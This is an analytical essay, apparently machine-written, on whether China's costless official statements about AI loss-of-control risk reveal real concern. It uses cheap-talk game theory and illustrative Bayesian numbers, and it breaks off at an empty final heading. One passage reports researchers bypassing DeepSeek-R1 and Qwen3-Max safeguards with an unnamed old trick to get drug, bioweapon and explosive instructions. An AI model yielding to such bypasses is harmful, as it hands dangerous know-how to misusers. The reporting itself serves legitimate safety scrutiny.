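# Do China's Costless Statements on AI Risk Carry Information?

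## What China has said about AI risk, and what a statement can reveal

Since 2023, Chinese officials have told foreign audiences, in speeches and policy papers, that artificial intelligence could slip out of human control. Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, joined them on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, a yearly trade fair and diplomatic gathering. He was attending in person for the first time, according to *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026). Near the end of his speech, he called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The state news agency Xinhua published the full text as *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026).

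It is hard to know what a foreign reader should conclude from that sentence, which is one line in a speech of more than a thousand words. Elsewhere in the speech Xi gave figures: 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. On safety he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but gave no date, budget or agency for any of them. A critic could check in 2031 whether China had delivered the 5,000 places, but could not check the promise to forestall loss of control in the same way.

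A sentence of this kind is a declaratory statement, which is a public claim by a government about its beliefs or intentions that does not itself commit resources or legally bind the government. Game theorists use a wider term, cheap talk, for any message that costs nothing to send and that nobody can enforce or directly verify. A costly signal, by contrast, is an action that a state would find too costly to take unless it held the belief or intention that the action suggests. For example, Beijing would send a costly signal if it kept a profitable model off the market for a year because the model had failed a safety test, but not if it only gave a speech in favour of safety tests.

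Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes harm on a very large scale. This could happen through misuse, such as someone building a biological weapon with its help, or through loss of control, where people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. Governments find misuse easy to condemn because a terrorist or criminal is to blame, but loss of control is more awkward to bring up because the country's own laboratories might have built the system. So it matters whether a Chinese official names either risk, and which one, or only asks for AI to be "safe".

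### The record, 2023 to 2026

At the UN Security Council's first discussion of AI, on 18 July 2023, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, warned of what amounted to loss of control. According to the Council's verbatim record, he asked states to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that humankind could "press the pause button at critical moments". *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, the English version from China's own mission, has "stop button" instead and warns of AI "turning into a runaway wild horse". In the same speech, Zhang complained of countries that form "exclusive small clubs" and obstruct the technological progress of others. He accuses certain developed countries of this in the UN interpreters' English, but only one in the mission's version.

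Three months later Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's first general statement of how the world should regulate the technology. He did so at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of states that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Within days Zhang asked the UN Secretary-General to circulate the text to the General Assembly (Zhang, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). In the full version, the ministry asked developers to ensure AI "always remains under human control" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). This request appears between data accuracy and traceability in a list of good engineering habits, and the ministry did not say what might happen if developers failed. It was more pointed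 about rivals, and objected to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain.

The most explicit wording of the period came in November 2023, in a document that China joined but did not write alone. Representatives of 28 countries, including China and the United States, and of the European Union met in England and agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They acknowledged "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Beijing's assent is evidence about its views, but weaker evidence than if its own officials had volunteered the phrases. The text was also easy to accept because the signatories resolved to keep talking and to support research, and left each country to make its own rules.

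The statements of 2025 were vaguer. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, answered a question on AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January, before an audience of executives and politicians. *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, 2025), the official summary, records that he compared AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver will not dare to accelerate without working brakes. He also warned of a Pandora's box and a "gray rhino", Chinese officials' term for a large and visible danger that people ignore. He used "gray rhino" to refer to "disorderly competition" between countries, and did not describe an AI system that escapes its makers.

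In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang told Chinese and foreign guests at the World AI Conference that AI "should be harnessed and controlled by humanity" and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the official summary translated by Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The same day, the conference released a thirteen-point programme, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). The tenth point, on safety, covers risk assessment, data protection, traceability and emergency response, which are all general safety measures. The preamble mentions "controllability" as one of several desirable qualities.

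Warnings about loss of control resumed in 2026, this time from China's top leaders. In June, Li told the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Dalian, China, that "we cannot ignore increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to an AFP report published in The Standard as *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing control*. Xi raised the risk about three weeks later in Shanghai. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank, wrote in DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control (失控) about AI specifically. In January, he had applied the idea to future technologies in general at a closed study session of the party's Politburo.

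Over time, the statements have come from higher-ranking speakers and the subject has gained prominence as a result, but the tone has not become steadily more alarmed. The pause button Zhang spoke of in 2023 is more concrete than anything Xi offered three years later. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, observed in the same DigiChina collection that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks on AI or mention it only dutifully, whereas Xi gave it a place of its own near the front.

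### Belief, intention and later pressure

A foreign ministry might want to learn from a Chinese statement on AI risk what Chinese leaders believe now, what they intend to do, and what others will later press them to do. The same statement can be good evidence about one of these and poor evidence about the others.

If Xi fears that AI systems could escape human control, he would plausibly say so, but he might also say so because the phrase is common at international meetings and repeating it carries no penalty. Lu pointed out that as Chinese models approach the frontier, China's leaders gain more from showing foreign audiences, some of them potential customers, that they share those audiences' worries. The wording is also ambiguous. Arcesati noted that "controllability" (可控) has long been a fixture of Chinese AI policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic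 technology. She found one hint of a more technical concern in Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, since an inherent risk could be a flaw in the model itself. But she did not think the speech showed clearly that China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intended.

Knowing what a government believes about AI risk is not enough to know what it intends to do. A government can sincerely fear AI and still press ahead because it expects its rivals to do so regardless. It can also regulate AI strictly to control what its citizens read, without any fear of runaway machines. Chinese leaders' metaphors give some indication of their intentions. Ding compared safety to the brakes that let a driver use the accelerator, and Xi spoke of AI as a fine steed that should gallop "with both speed and stability". Both men presented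 safety as a condition of going fast. An observer who took their words at face value would expect more testing and monitoring in China, but hardly a slowdown.

Later pressure works differently because the statement itself can help cause China to act. Suppose Xi thinks loss of control is a Western fad and a speechwriter added the line to please foreign guests. It is still Xi's public statement, so a Chinese official who wants a budget for safety testing can cite it. A foreign diplomat can read it back to his Chinese counterpart and ask what measures Beijing has refined lately. A Chinese negotiator who wanted to call the whole subject a pretext for holding China back would first have to explain away his own leader's words. Each of these effects makes it somewhat more likely that China will act on the risk, even if Xi didn't mean what he said.

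A statement can help predict what a government will do even if it is no evidence of what the government thinks. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, lists "tying hands" as a type of costly signal, in which a government makes a public commitment that does it no harm at the time but damages its political standing or reputation if it later backs down. Whether backing down does such damage depends on who is listening and what power they have, and China's leaders answer to no opposition party or free press. A statement could even make action less likely, because a government that has been praised for its concern may feel less need to act on it.

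Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy, has already made a forecast of this sort. She wrote for DigiChina that she expects the July speech to bring more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. Her forecast depends only on Chinese regulators taking their cue from Xi, whether or not he himself worries about superintelligence.

Western governments have to decide whether to negotiate with Beijing about AI and what to offer, so it matters to them whether Chinese leaders mean their warnings. If the leaders are worried and Western officials dismiss what they say, both sides may miss out on rules that each would have accepted. If Western officials believe leaders who are indifferent, a Western government might restrain its own companies, or relax its limits on advanced chip sales, and get nothing in return. But if public statements constrain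 what Beijing does later, a negotiator has reason to seek more of them, and more precise ones, even from a counterpart he distrusts.

When Asia-Pacific leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi urged Donald Trump to join him in addressing AI risks and keeping the technology under human control, while Trump rejected global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Washington tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China the same week, according to the AFP report in The Standard, *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in December, for the fourth time that year, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi calls for free and open trade at APEC summit*.

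### Two readings of the same speech

Informed readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the record. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI, keeps a running list of quotations titled *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The October 2026 version has thirteen entries, starting with Xi's speech, and MIRI presents them as evidence of a "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, published the contrary view in its online magazine, The Strategist. *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* (2026) concludes that Xi "said all the right words" but that the campaign behind them is largely self-serving, a way to catch up in the technology and export illiberal values.

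The difference comes partly from which sentences each side quotes. MIRI quotes Xi's call for laws, monitoring and early warning to "ensure that AI is always under human control", but not his next sentence, which asked listeners to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". The Strategist quotes that second sentence and calls it a brazen attack on American export restrictions. Both quotations are accurate, but Xi made the two demands together, as Zhang had done at the Security Council three years earlier, and a reader who ignores either one will misunderstand the speech.

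MIRI's list also includes speakers of very different standing. Only scientists and academics on it, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, use the words "extinction" and "existential". No Chinese leader on the list goes that far. The closest statement from an official body is in a standards committee's framework of September 2026, which mentions AI whose evolution might "exceed human anticipation and control". The scientists' views are good evidence that the idea circulates in China among people with access to government, but much weaker evidence of what the Politburo thinks.

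The ASPI article quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who argues that China wants foreign models, talent and chips because it needs them at this stage. Gao may well be right, and that would explain why Xi talks of openness. But it doesn't explain why Xi would bring up loss of control, which gives other countries a reason to restrict access to powerful technology. A selfish motive also doesn't rule out real fear, since a government that expected AI to escape its control would have strong selfish reasons to prevent it. As a historical parallel, the article cites a treaty against weapons in outer space that China and Russia proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014. The treaty attracted little support, which is some evidence of how persuasive China is but little evidence of whether it was sincere.

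Neither piece compares the statements with what a Chinese government unconcerned about catastrophic risk would have said in the same settings. If such a government would have used the same words, MIRI's thirteen entries are no stronger evidence than one would be, and they don't support ASPI's reasonable suspicion either.

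## The argument that costless statements reveal nothing

Suppose China's leaders did not worry about catastrophic AI risk at all. They would still have had reasons to let Xi call for measures against loss of control. Sceptics of the Chinese statements start from this point, and their argument has four steps:

1. A China that was unconcerned about catastrophic AI risk would also gain from sounding concerned.
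2. Sounding concerned costs nothing.
3. So a concerned China and an unconcerned China would say the same things.
4. So a rational listener who hears a warning learns nothing about which China is speaking.

In game theory, a speaker's type is the private fact that a listener wants to learn, which here is China's level of concern. Types pool when they all send the same message. If they pool, step 4 follows, so any dispute has to be about the earlier steps.

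The general form of the argument comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), in which the political scientist James Fearon tried to explain why states fight when both would do better to settle. In his model, state A decides how much of a disputed territory to grab, and state B then either gives way or goes to war. Only B knows how willing it is to fight. The more A grabs, the more it gains if B gives way, but the greater the risk of war.

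A could ask B, so Fearon lets B announce anything it likes before A moves, at no cost to either side. He proves that A will make the same demand whatever B announces, leaving aside cases where A picks its demand at random, and that allowing announcements doesn't change the risk of war. If A demanded less after hearing certain words, B would say them whether it was resolute or timid, so A would have no reason to demand less.

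The same reasoning applies if A is a foreign government deciding what to offer China on AI. If the United States relaxed its chip controls whenever Chinese leaders sounded worried enough about AI risk, leaders who cared only about chips would sound worried too. Fearon's model doesn't fit this case perfectly, because it assumes that every type of B wants the same thing from A, whereas a concerned China might want safety rules that an unconcerned one would rather avoid.

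Fearon thought a signal could be informative only if a less resolute state might not want to send it, as with mobilizing troops or signing an alliance treaty. But he noted two exceptions in footnotes. Cheap talk can matter in some kinds of bargaining, for instance by showing that a party is willing to negotiate seriously, and a state that expects many similar encounters may tell the truth to protect its reputation. Both exceptions could apply to China, which will be negotiating over AI for years.

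### What an unconcerned China would gain

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, argued in late 2025 that China's leaders see AI mainly as a way to raise the country's global standing. He cited the government's 2017 AI plan, which ranked international status above security and economic growth among the technology's benefits. He also cited a 2018 Politburo session at which Xi spoke of a "lead goose effect", referring to the goose that the rest of the flock follows. A country that wants to lead on global AI rules would clearly benefit from a reputation for caution.

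Colville also sees China's statements as an appeal to developing countries. China has set up AI cooperation schemes through the UN, the BRICS group of emerging economies and other bodies, and he regards these as ways to export Chinese products and rules. His best evidence is an expert commentary that accompanied a safety framework from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework borrowed phrases from the international AI safety community, and the experts wrote that it would help in "laying the foundation for Chinese AI to expand globally". They come close to admitting the sceptics' first premise. But an exporter who wants a reputation for safety can also get one by making safe products, so the commentary doesn't show that the framework is empty.

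Opposition to American export controls is the easiest motive to document because Beijing states it openly. In January 2025, when Washington announced new controls on AI exports, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025*, 2025). Xi used almost the same phrase eighteen months later, in the sentence of his Shanghai speech that ASPI read as an attack on those controls.

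Chinese writers make the same accusation against the United States. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argued that American terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy that give export controls "a respectable name". If rivalry makes safety talk useful to Beijing, it also makes such talk useful to Washington and American companies, so anyone who discounts one side's warnings for this reason should discount the other's.

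The charge that Beijing talks up the danger to slow the United States has much less support. Donald Trump came closest to making it in September 2026, when he complained that critics of AI were playing into the hands of people who want to stop it and added "that could also be China", as Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reported. But he was talking about critics in general, not about Chinese statements.

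Events that month partly tested this charge. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow their most advanced work, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. If China mainly wanted to slow the Americans, it might have welcomed the call. Instead, Guo said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

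"Fear-mongering" makes it sound as if Guo was dismissing the risks of AI. But the Chinese transcript, in Guancha's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026), says 威胁叙事, or "threat narratives", which is how the state-run Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* translated it. Guo was answering a Reuters question that mentioned Amodei's view that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security, so he was probably objecting to the portrayal of China as a threat. Zhu Feida of Singapore Management University read the ministry's position this way in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*, saying that China takes the risks of AI models seriously but objects when outsiders treat its AI development as a threat. The same report noted that Amodei wanted to combine the slowdown with a ban on selling advanced chips to China. Beijing could hardly welcome the slowdown without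 seeming to accept the ban, so its refusal is only weak evidence about its motives.

The next day Bloomberg asked Guo to elaborate and to say how China assesses the risk of someone using AI to make biological weapons. Guo called for governments to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", in the English wording of Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He pointed to a new version of the national safety framework, published the day before, and said no country or company could solve the problem alone. He neither endorsed nor rejected a slowdown. On biological weapons, he promised only in general terms to prevent "abuse and misuse". Either a worried government that disliked Amodei's terms or an indifferent one with a prepared script could have given these answers.

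The sceptics' first premise also has a weakness, because it requires at least some listeners to believe China's warnings. If everyone ignored them, an unconcerned China would gain nothing by making them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, in which messages have no relation to the truth and listeners ignore them. Colville thinks some listeners do believe the warnings, and he was replying to scientists who had written in the journal Nature that China leads the world in AI governance. Because the statements are costless, even a few such listeners would make them worthwhile.

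### How far a warning should move a listener

A listener learns nothing from a warning, as the sceptics conclude, only if China would be equally likely to issue it whether or not it was concerned. Otherwise, what the listener learns depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a concerned state would issue the warning divided by the probability that an unconcerned one would. Nobody has measured these probabilities for China, so all the figures here are illustrative.

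Imagine 1,000 possible Chinas, of which 300 have leaders who are concerned about catastrophic AI risk. A listener who knows nothing else should put the chance of concern at 30%. Suppose that 95% of the concerned Chinas and 90% of the unconcerned ones would make a general call to keep AI under control. Then 285 concerned Chinas and 630 unconcerned ones would make the call. A listener who hears it should put the chance of concern at 285 out of 915, or about 31%, which is roughly one percentage point higher than before.

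A more demanding statement could do much better. Suppose an official names a dangerous capability and says what regulators will do when a model has it. Perhaps only 40% of concerned Chinas would go that far, but only 10% of unconcerned ones would. There would then be 120 concerned speakers and 70 unconcerned ones, and the estimate would rise from 30% to about 63%. The same results come from multiplying the starting odds by the likelihood ratio:

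odds after the statement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The starting odds are 3 to 7. The general call has a likelihood ratio of 95/90, or about 1.06, and the detailed statement has a ratio of 4. A statement isn't informative just because it is rare. If 10% of each group would make the detailed statement, its ratio would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 30%.

Unconcerned states would have reason to avoid the detailed statement, even though both are costless. A detailed promise gives critics something to check later, and a government that considers the risk unimportant may not have done the work needed to write one. The main reply to the sceptics is therefore that two governments may find it equally easy to say "AI must remain under human control" without being equally ready to say how.

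Silence can also carry information. In the example of the general call, 15 concerned Chinas and 70 unconcerned ones would say nothing, so a listener who expected a warning and did not get one should lower the estimated chance that China is concerned to about 18%. That is a much larger change than a warning would produce. The vaguer statements of 2025 are therefore worth noticing, though the officials who made them may have been reticent because they were promoting AI to foreign guests.

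The changes from year to year somewhat weaken the strictest version of the sceptics' argument. If China would take every free opportunity to sound alarmed, whether or not its leaders were worried, it is hard to explain why a Chinese ambassador spoke of a pause button in 2023 and a vice premier spoke instead of disorderly competition in 2025. Evidently something other than cost affects what officials say. It could be how worried the leaders are, but it could just as easily be the audience or the state of relations with Washington.

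Repetition may also mislead readers into thinking that the evidence is growing. The MIRI list includes Li Qiang's call in July 2025 for a global governance framework "that has broad consensus". Fourteen months later, Guo asked for a global framework based on broad consensus in his answer to Bloomberg. He also spoke of "inherent and secondary risks", the pair of terms that Xi had used in Shanghai.

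Suppose Chinese officials make the general call ten times. The listener can multiply the odds by 95/90 for each call only if, given China's true level of concern, hearing one call does not make the next more likely. Under that condition, the ten calls would raise the estimate from 30% to about 42%, and ten detailed statements would make the listener almost certain. The condition fails when a spokesman repeats a phrase his superiors have approved. He would repeat it whether or not they were worried, so the repetitions have a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the listener should stay near 31%.

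A later statement deserves separate weight if it has new content, or if the speaker could easily have said something else. When Bloomberg asked about biological weapons, Guo could have described the threat or named a test for it, but he kept to familiar language. An outsider can learn a little from that about how closely spokesmen follow their scripts, and less about what the Politburo thinks.

### What Chinese companies promised and did

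Sceptics also compare what China says with what its AI companies do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies promised to set limits on dangerous capabilities and to plan what to do if a model crossed them. The organizers had approached several Chinese companies, but *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that only Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed at the summit.

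In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic version. They promised to test their models for severe threats by attacking them as an adversary would, disclose what the models could and could not do, and set up internal structures for safety. Singer, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, found some of the wording identical to the Seoul text. But the Chinese text did not focus on red lines and what to do after crossing them. He suggested that Beijing did not want to appear to be overregulating AI after its harsh treatment of technology companies during the pandemic years.

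The signatories' promises may count for more than similar promises would in the West. The consortium that organized them takes guidance from China's industry ministry. Singer noted that the consortium's earlier voluntary pledge had formed a basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

In July 2025 companies renewed the commitments under China's new AI safety association, with slightly more emphasis on the risks of the most advanced models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was absent this time but does not explain why. If signing had no downside and made a company look good, DeepSeek had little reason to stay away, so its absence suggests that even a voluntary pledge has some downside.

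The same article reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. The finding is damaging, but it probably concerns very few companies, because only one had signed at the summit. The article also described compliance elsewhere as patchy.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides more recent evidence. The institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts, including Yi Zeng, to grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 2026. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and DeepSeek received an F. Six months earlier, Z.ai and DeepSeek had both received a D. None of the three had published a safety framework, the document in which a developer says which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do about them. The institute criticized all three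 for "complete passivity" in leaving the most serious risks to government guidance.

The comparison with other countries is less one-sided than those grades suggest. Anthropic came first with only a C+. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral both failed, and Mistral scored lower than DeepSeek. The index also found that reassuring talk by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' behaviour. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), credited Chinese rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents with making Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on some measures.

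Colville and his colleagues at the China Media Project tested the gap between rhetoric and practice. In about five minutes, they used an old trick to get around the safeguards of DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and obtained instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and explosives. Colville wrote that OpenAI had long since blocked the trick and closed the group's accounts after a single attempt. He asked why a country so fixated on regulating AI lagged behind on something so basic.

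Colville argued that safety gives way when it conflicts with national strategy. Chinese developers release many of their best models for anyone to download, which makes misuse harder to prevent, and Xi has promised to deepen cooperation with other countries on open models. Colville therefore thinks Beijing will not reverse course. The tests were informal and covered only two models. They show that two companies had poor safeguards, but inferring what China's leaders believe from that takes several more steps.

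One of those steps is to rule out low capacity. A government may want its companies to test for dangerous capabilities but lack the people to make them do it well. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that the safety association had no dedicated staff or budget, and that Chinese work on evaluating risk was far less mature than American or British work. But capacity was growing. That July the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a detailed procedure for managing the risks of advanced models. The same month a research institute under the industry ministry rated fifteen models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and put nine of them at medium risk, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. Most of the test results the institute has reported are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell which company needs to improve.

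The Chinese state regulates AI strictly when it wants to, so low capacity can't be the whole explanation. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argued in 2024 that Beijing combines tight control of information with rules that otherwise favour the industry. The state invests in AI companies and buys from them as well as regulating them. It also needs growth and fears falling behind the United States. Officials must answer for what chatbots say about politics today, and they have less reason to act on a danger that still looks speculative.

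Zhang's account suggests that preventing AI catastrophe is a low priority in Beijing, which doesn't mean that leaders' concern is insincere. A leader can sincerely worry about losing control of AI and still worry more about unemployment or American chips. But a sincere, low-priority worry may be little more useful than a pretended one for predicting what China will do.

Inaction is also evidence, and a listener can treat it in the same way as a statement. After the general call, the listener's estimate that the government is concerned was 31%. Suppose leading developers would lack published safety frameworks 90% of the time under an unconcerned government and 60% of the time under a concerned one. The lack of frameworks should then lower the estimate to about 23%. If limited capacity and competing priorities raise the 60% to 80%, the estimate falls only to about 29%.

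## When partly shared interests make a statement credible

To improve on those illustrative probabilities, a listener would need a reason to expect a concerned China and an unconcerned one to say different things when all statements are costless. They may do so because they want the listener to respond differently. In Fearon's model, every type of state wants the same concession, so every type says whatever would win it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows what changes when types want different things.

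Farrell and Rabin give the example of Sally, who applies to a company with two vacancies. One job is demanding and suits an able person, while the other suits someone less able, who would find the harder work stressful. Only Sally knows how able she is, but the company can believe what she tells it, because a lie would land her in a job she disliked. Farrell and Rabin call this kind of message self-signalling, meaning that the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. If the demanding job paid so well that Sally wanted it whatever her ability, she would always claim high ability, and the company would learn nothing from her claim even when it was true.

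A government may want a statement believed only if it is true, or it may want it believed either way. Suppose Beijing told Washington that criminals had stolen a dangerous AI model from a Chinese laboratory and asked for help finding them. If the story were false, Beijing would have drawn American investigators' attention to its laboratories and gained nothing. By contrast, Beijing would like Washington to believe that China's army has no use for advanced chips whether or not that is true.

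In his lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Sobel (2007) gives two conditions that costless talk must meet to be informative. Different types of speaker must want different responses, and the speaker and listener must have some interest in common. A Chinese warning about AI meets the first condition only if a China concerned about AI risk would want a response that an unconcerned China would not. Joint safety tests could be such a response, because they would let foreigners examine Chinese models. Extra chips would not be, because China would want them whether or not it was concerned.

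### How bias makes a message vaguer

Sally's interests either match the company's or clash with them completely. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models the cases in between. In the model, a speaker knows a fact that the listener doesn't, and sends a message. The listener then takes an action that affects them both.

In the standard version, the hidden fact is a number t between 0 and 1, and all values are equally likely. Here t can stand for how concerned China's leaders are about catastrophic AI risk. The listener's action, a, is how much a foreign government invests in cooperating with China on AI safety, measured on the same scale. The foreign government wants to match its investment to China's concern, since a worried partner will do more with it. China would like somewhat more investment than that, perhaps because cooperation also brings status. The size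 of this gap is the bias, b, and both sides know it:

listener's loss = (a − t)²

speaker's loss = (a − t − b)²

Suppose b is 0.10 and China's concern is 0.50. If the foreign government knew this, it would invest 0.50, but China would prefer that it invest 0.60. If the foreign government believed whatever number it heard, China would say 0.60. If the foreign government learned to subtract 0.10, China would say 0.70, and so on. As Farrell and Rabin point out, this proves only that precise claims are useless. If the foreign government distinguishes just a few broad messages, the smallest exaggeration available to China may be too large to benefit it.

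With a bias of 0.10, two messages can be credible. China sends a mild one if its concern is below 0.30 and a strong one if it is above. The foreign government can't tell where in each band China's concern lies, so it invests the midpoint, which is 0.15 after the mild message and 0.65 after the strong one. Leaders whose concern is 0.20 would like an investment of 0.30. The mild message gets them 0.15 too little and the strong one would get them 0.35 too much, so they truthfully send the mild one. Leaders at exactly 0.30 want 0.40, which is 0.25 away from both investments, so they don't mind which message they send. Leaders with greater concern prefer the strong message.

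By the same reasoning, the speaker's preferred action at each cut-off must lie halfway between the two actions on offer. Because those actions are the midpoints of the bands on either side, the upper band must be 4b longer than the lower one. Equivalently, the next cut-off is twice the current one, minus the previous one, plus 4b (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4*). All the bands have to fit between 0 and 1, so a larger bias leaves room for fewer of them.

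| Bias (b) | Most messages that can stay distinct | Cut-offs | Listener's remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 19% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 37% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 100% |

The last column gives the listener's average squared error as a share of what it would be with no message at all. Even a modest bias does a lot of damage, though much less than the sceptics' argument would suggest. (In 2021 Kono and Kandori, in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself stands.)

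The bands are also uneven. With a bias of 0.05, the weakest message covers about an eighth of the range and the strongest covers more than half. A speaker inclined to exaggerate is therefore most informative when admitting to little concern. If Chinese leaders described their fear as extreme, a listener who knew their bias would conclude only that the fear was somewhere in the top band, and more vivid wording would not narrow that range.

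China would lose from this vagueness too. In this version of the model, the speaker's average loss equals the listener's plus b², so both do better when messages carry more information, as Wolitzky notes. Chinese leaders who were truly alarmed would therefore have good reason to regret any reputation for exaggeration.

### Why listeners can ignore honest speakers

Communication can fail even when there is no bias. Suppose the foreign government ignores Chinese statements about AI. Then China's drafters have no reason to make the statements match what the leaders think, and may as well use stock phrases. And if the statements are stock phrases, the foreign government is right to ignore them. Neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, so this is an equilibrium. It is called a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one.

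Farrell and Rabin think it is absurd to expect babbling where interests match and people share a language. Listeners normally start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. For babbling to occur in Sally's case, the company would have to refuse, for no reason, to understand the words "I have high ability".

Diplomats have more excuse than the company for not listening. They work across two languages and have had plenty of practice skimming communiqués and other Chinese official prose. An American official who has learned to skip the paragraph on AI safety would miss the one statement that someone in Beijing had worded carefully. Empty statements in the past therefore don't prove that the two governments have nothing to tell each other, because both governments may have fallen into the habit of not listening.

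### Which AI dangers the two sides share

The size of the bias depends on the danger under discussion and on what the listener is likely to do about it. The two governments' interests probably overlap most on misuse by terrorists or criminals. An engineered virus would spread across borders, and neither government would gain from an attack by a group it doesn't control. If China took this danger seriously, it would want foreign help with testing models and tracing culprits; otherwise, it would see little point in disclosing what its own models could do.

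There is also a strong common interest in avoiding accidents, such as the failure of an AI system that runs part of a power grid or trades on financial markets. But governments dislike admitting to accidents, so China is probably biased towards saying too little about them. The model then applies in reverse, and the listener learns a good deal from an admission but little from an assurance that all is well. The same may be true of misuse if Chinese officials expect foreigners to respond to an admission by demanding that Chinese companies stop releasing their models for anyone to download.

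Loss of control is a harder case. Nobody benefits from a system that no one can stop, whoever built it. The two governments could therefore agree on a measure that bound both of them, such as a duty to report when a model evades its controls, but they would disagree about one that fell mainly on one side. A country that is behind gains if the leader slows down, whether or not it fears losing control of AI, so its warnings reveal little if the leader is expected to respond by slowing down.

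Statements about relative advantage are the least credible. If one side's gain is the other's loss, China wants foreigners to lower their guard whatever its real intentions. Wolitzky notes that in a strictly zero-sum game, no message can make either side better off than if messages carried no information. Military rivalry comes closest to being zero-sum, so foreign governments should learn almost nothing from a Chinese assurance that its military AI is purely defensive. Trade benefits both sides, so economic claims may deserve slightly more weight.

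The model therefore predicts that Chinese statements will be more informative about misuse, accidents and loss of control than about military or economic competition. Xi spoke about both kinds of topic in his Shanghai speech. A reader could largely discount his complaint about overstretching national security and still give some weight to his call for human control. But the call deserves that weight only if Washington is unlikely to loosen chip controls in response to Chinese expressions of worry.

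Foreign governments can therefore make Chinese statements more informative by choosing how they respond to them. An offer of joint testing or an incident hotline appeals mainly to a government that fears incidents. Responding with a penalty, such as the chip ban Amodei proposed, can discourage even a government that fears incidents from saying so.

The record so far gives the prediction little support. Biological weapons are clearly a shared danger, yet Guo's answer to Bloomberg about them was no more specific than his other remarks. But a spokesman's answer to a reporter is a poor test of the prediction, because no particular listener was about to act on it.

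### What people do in the laboratory

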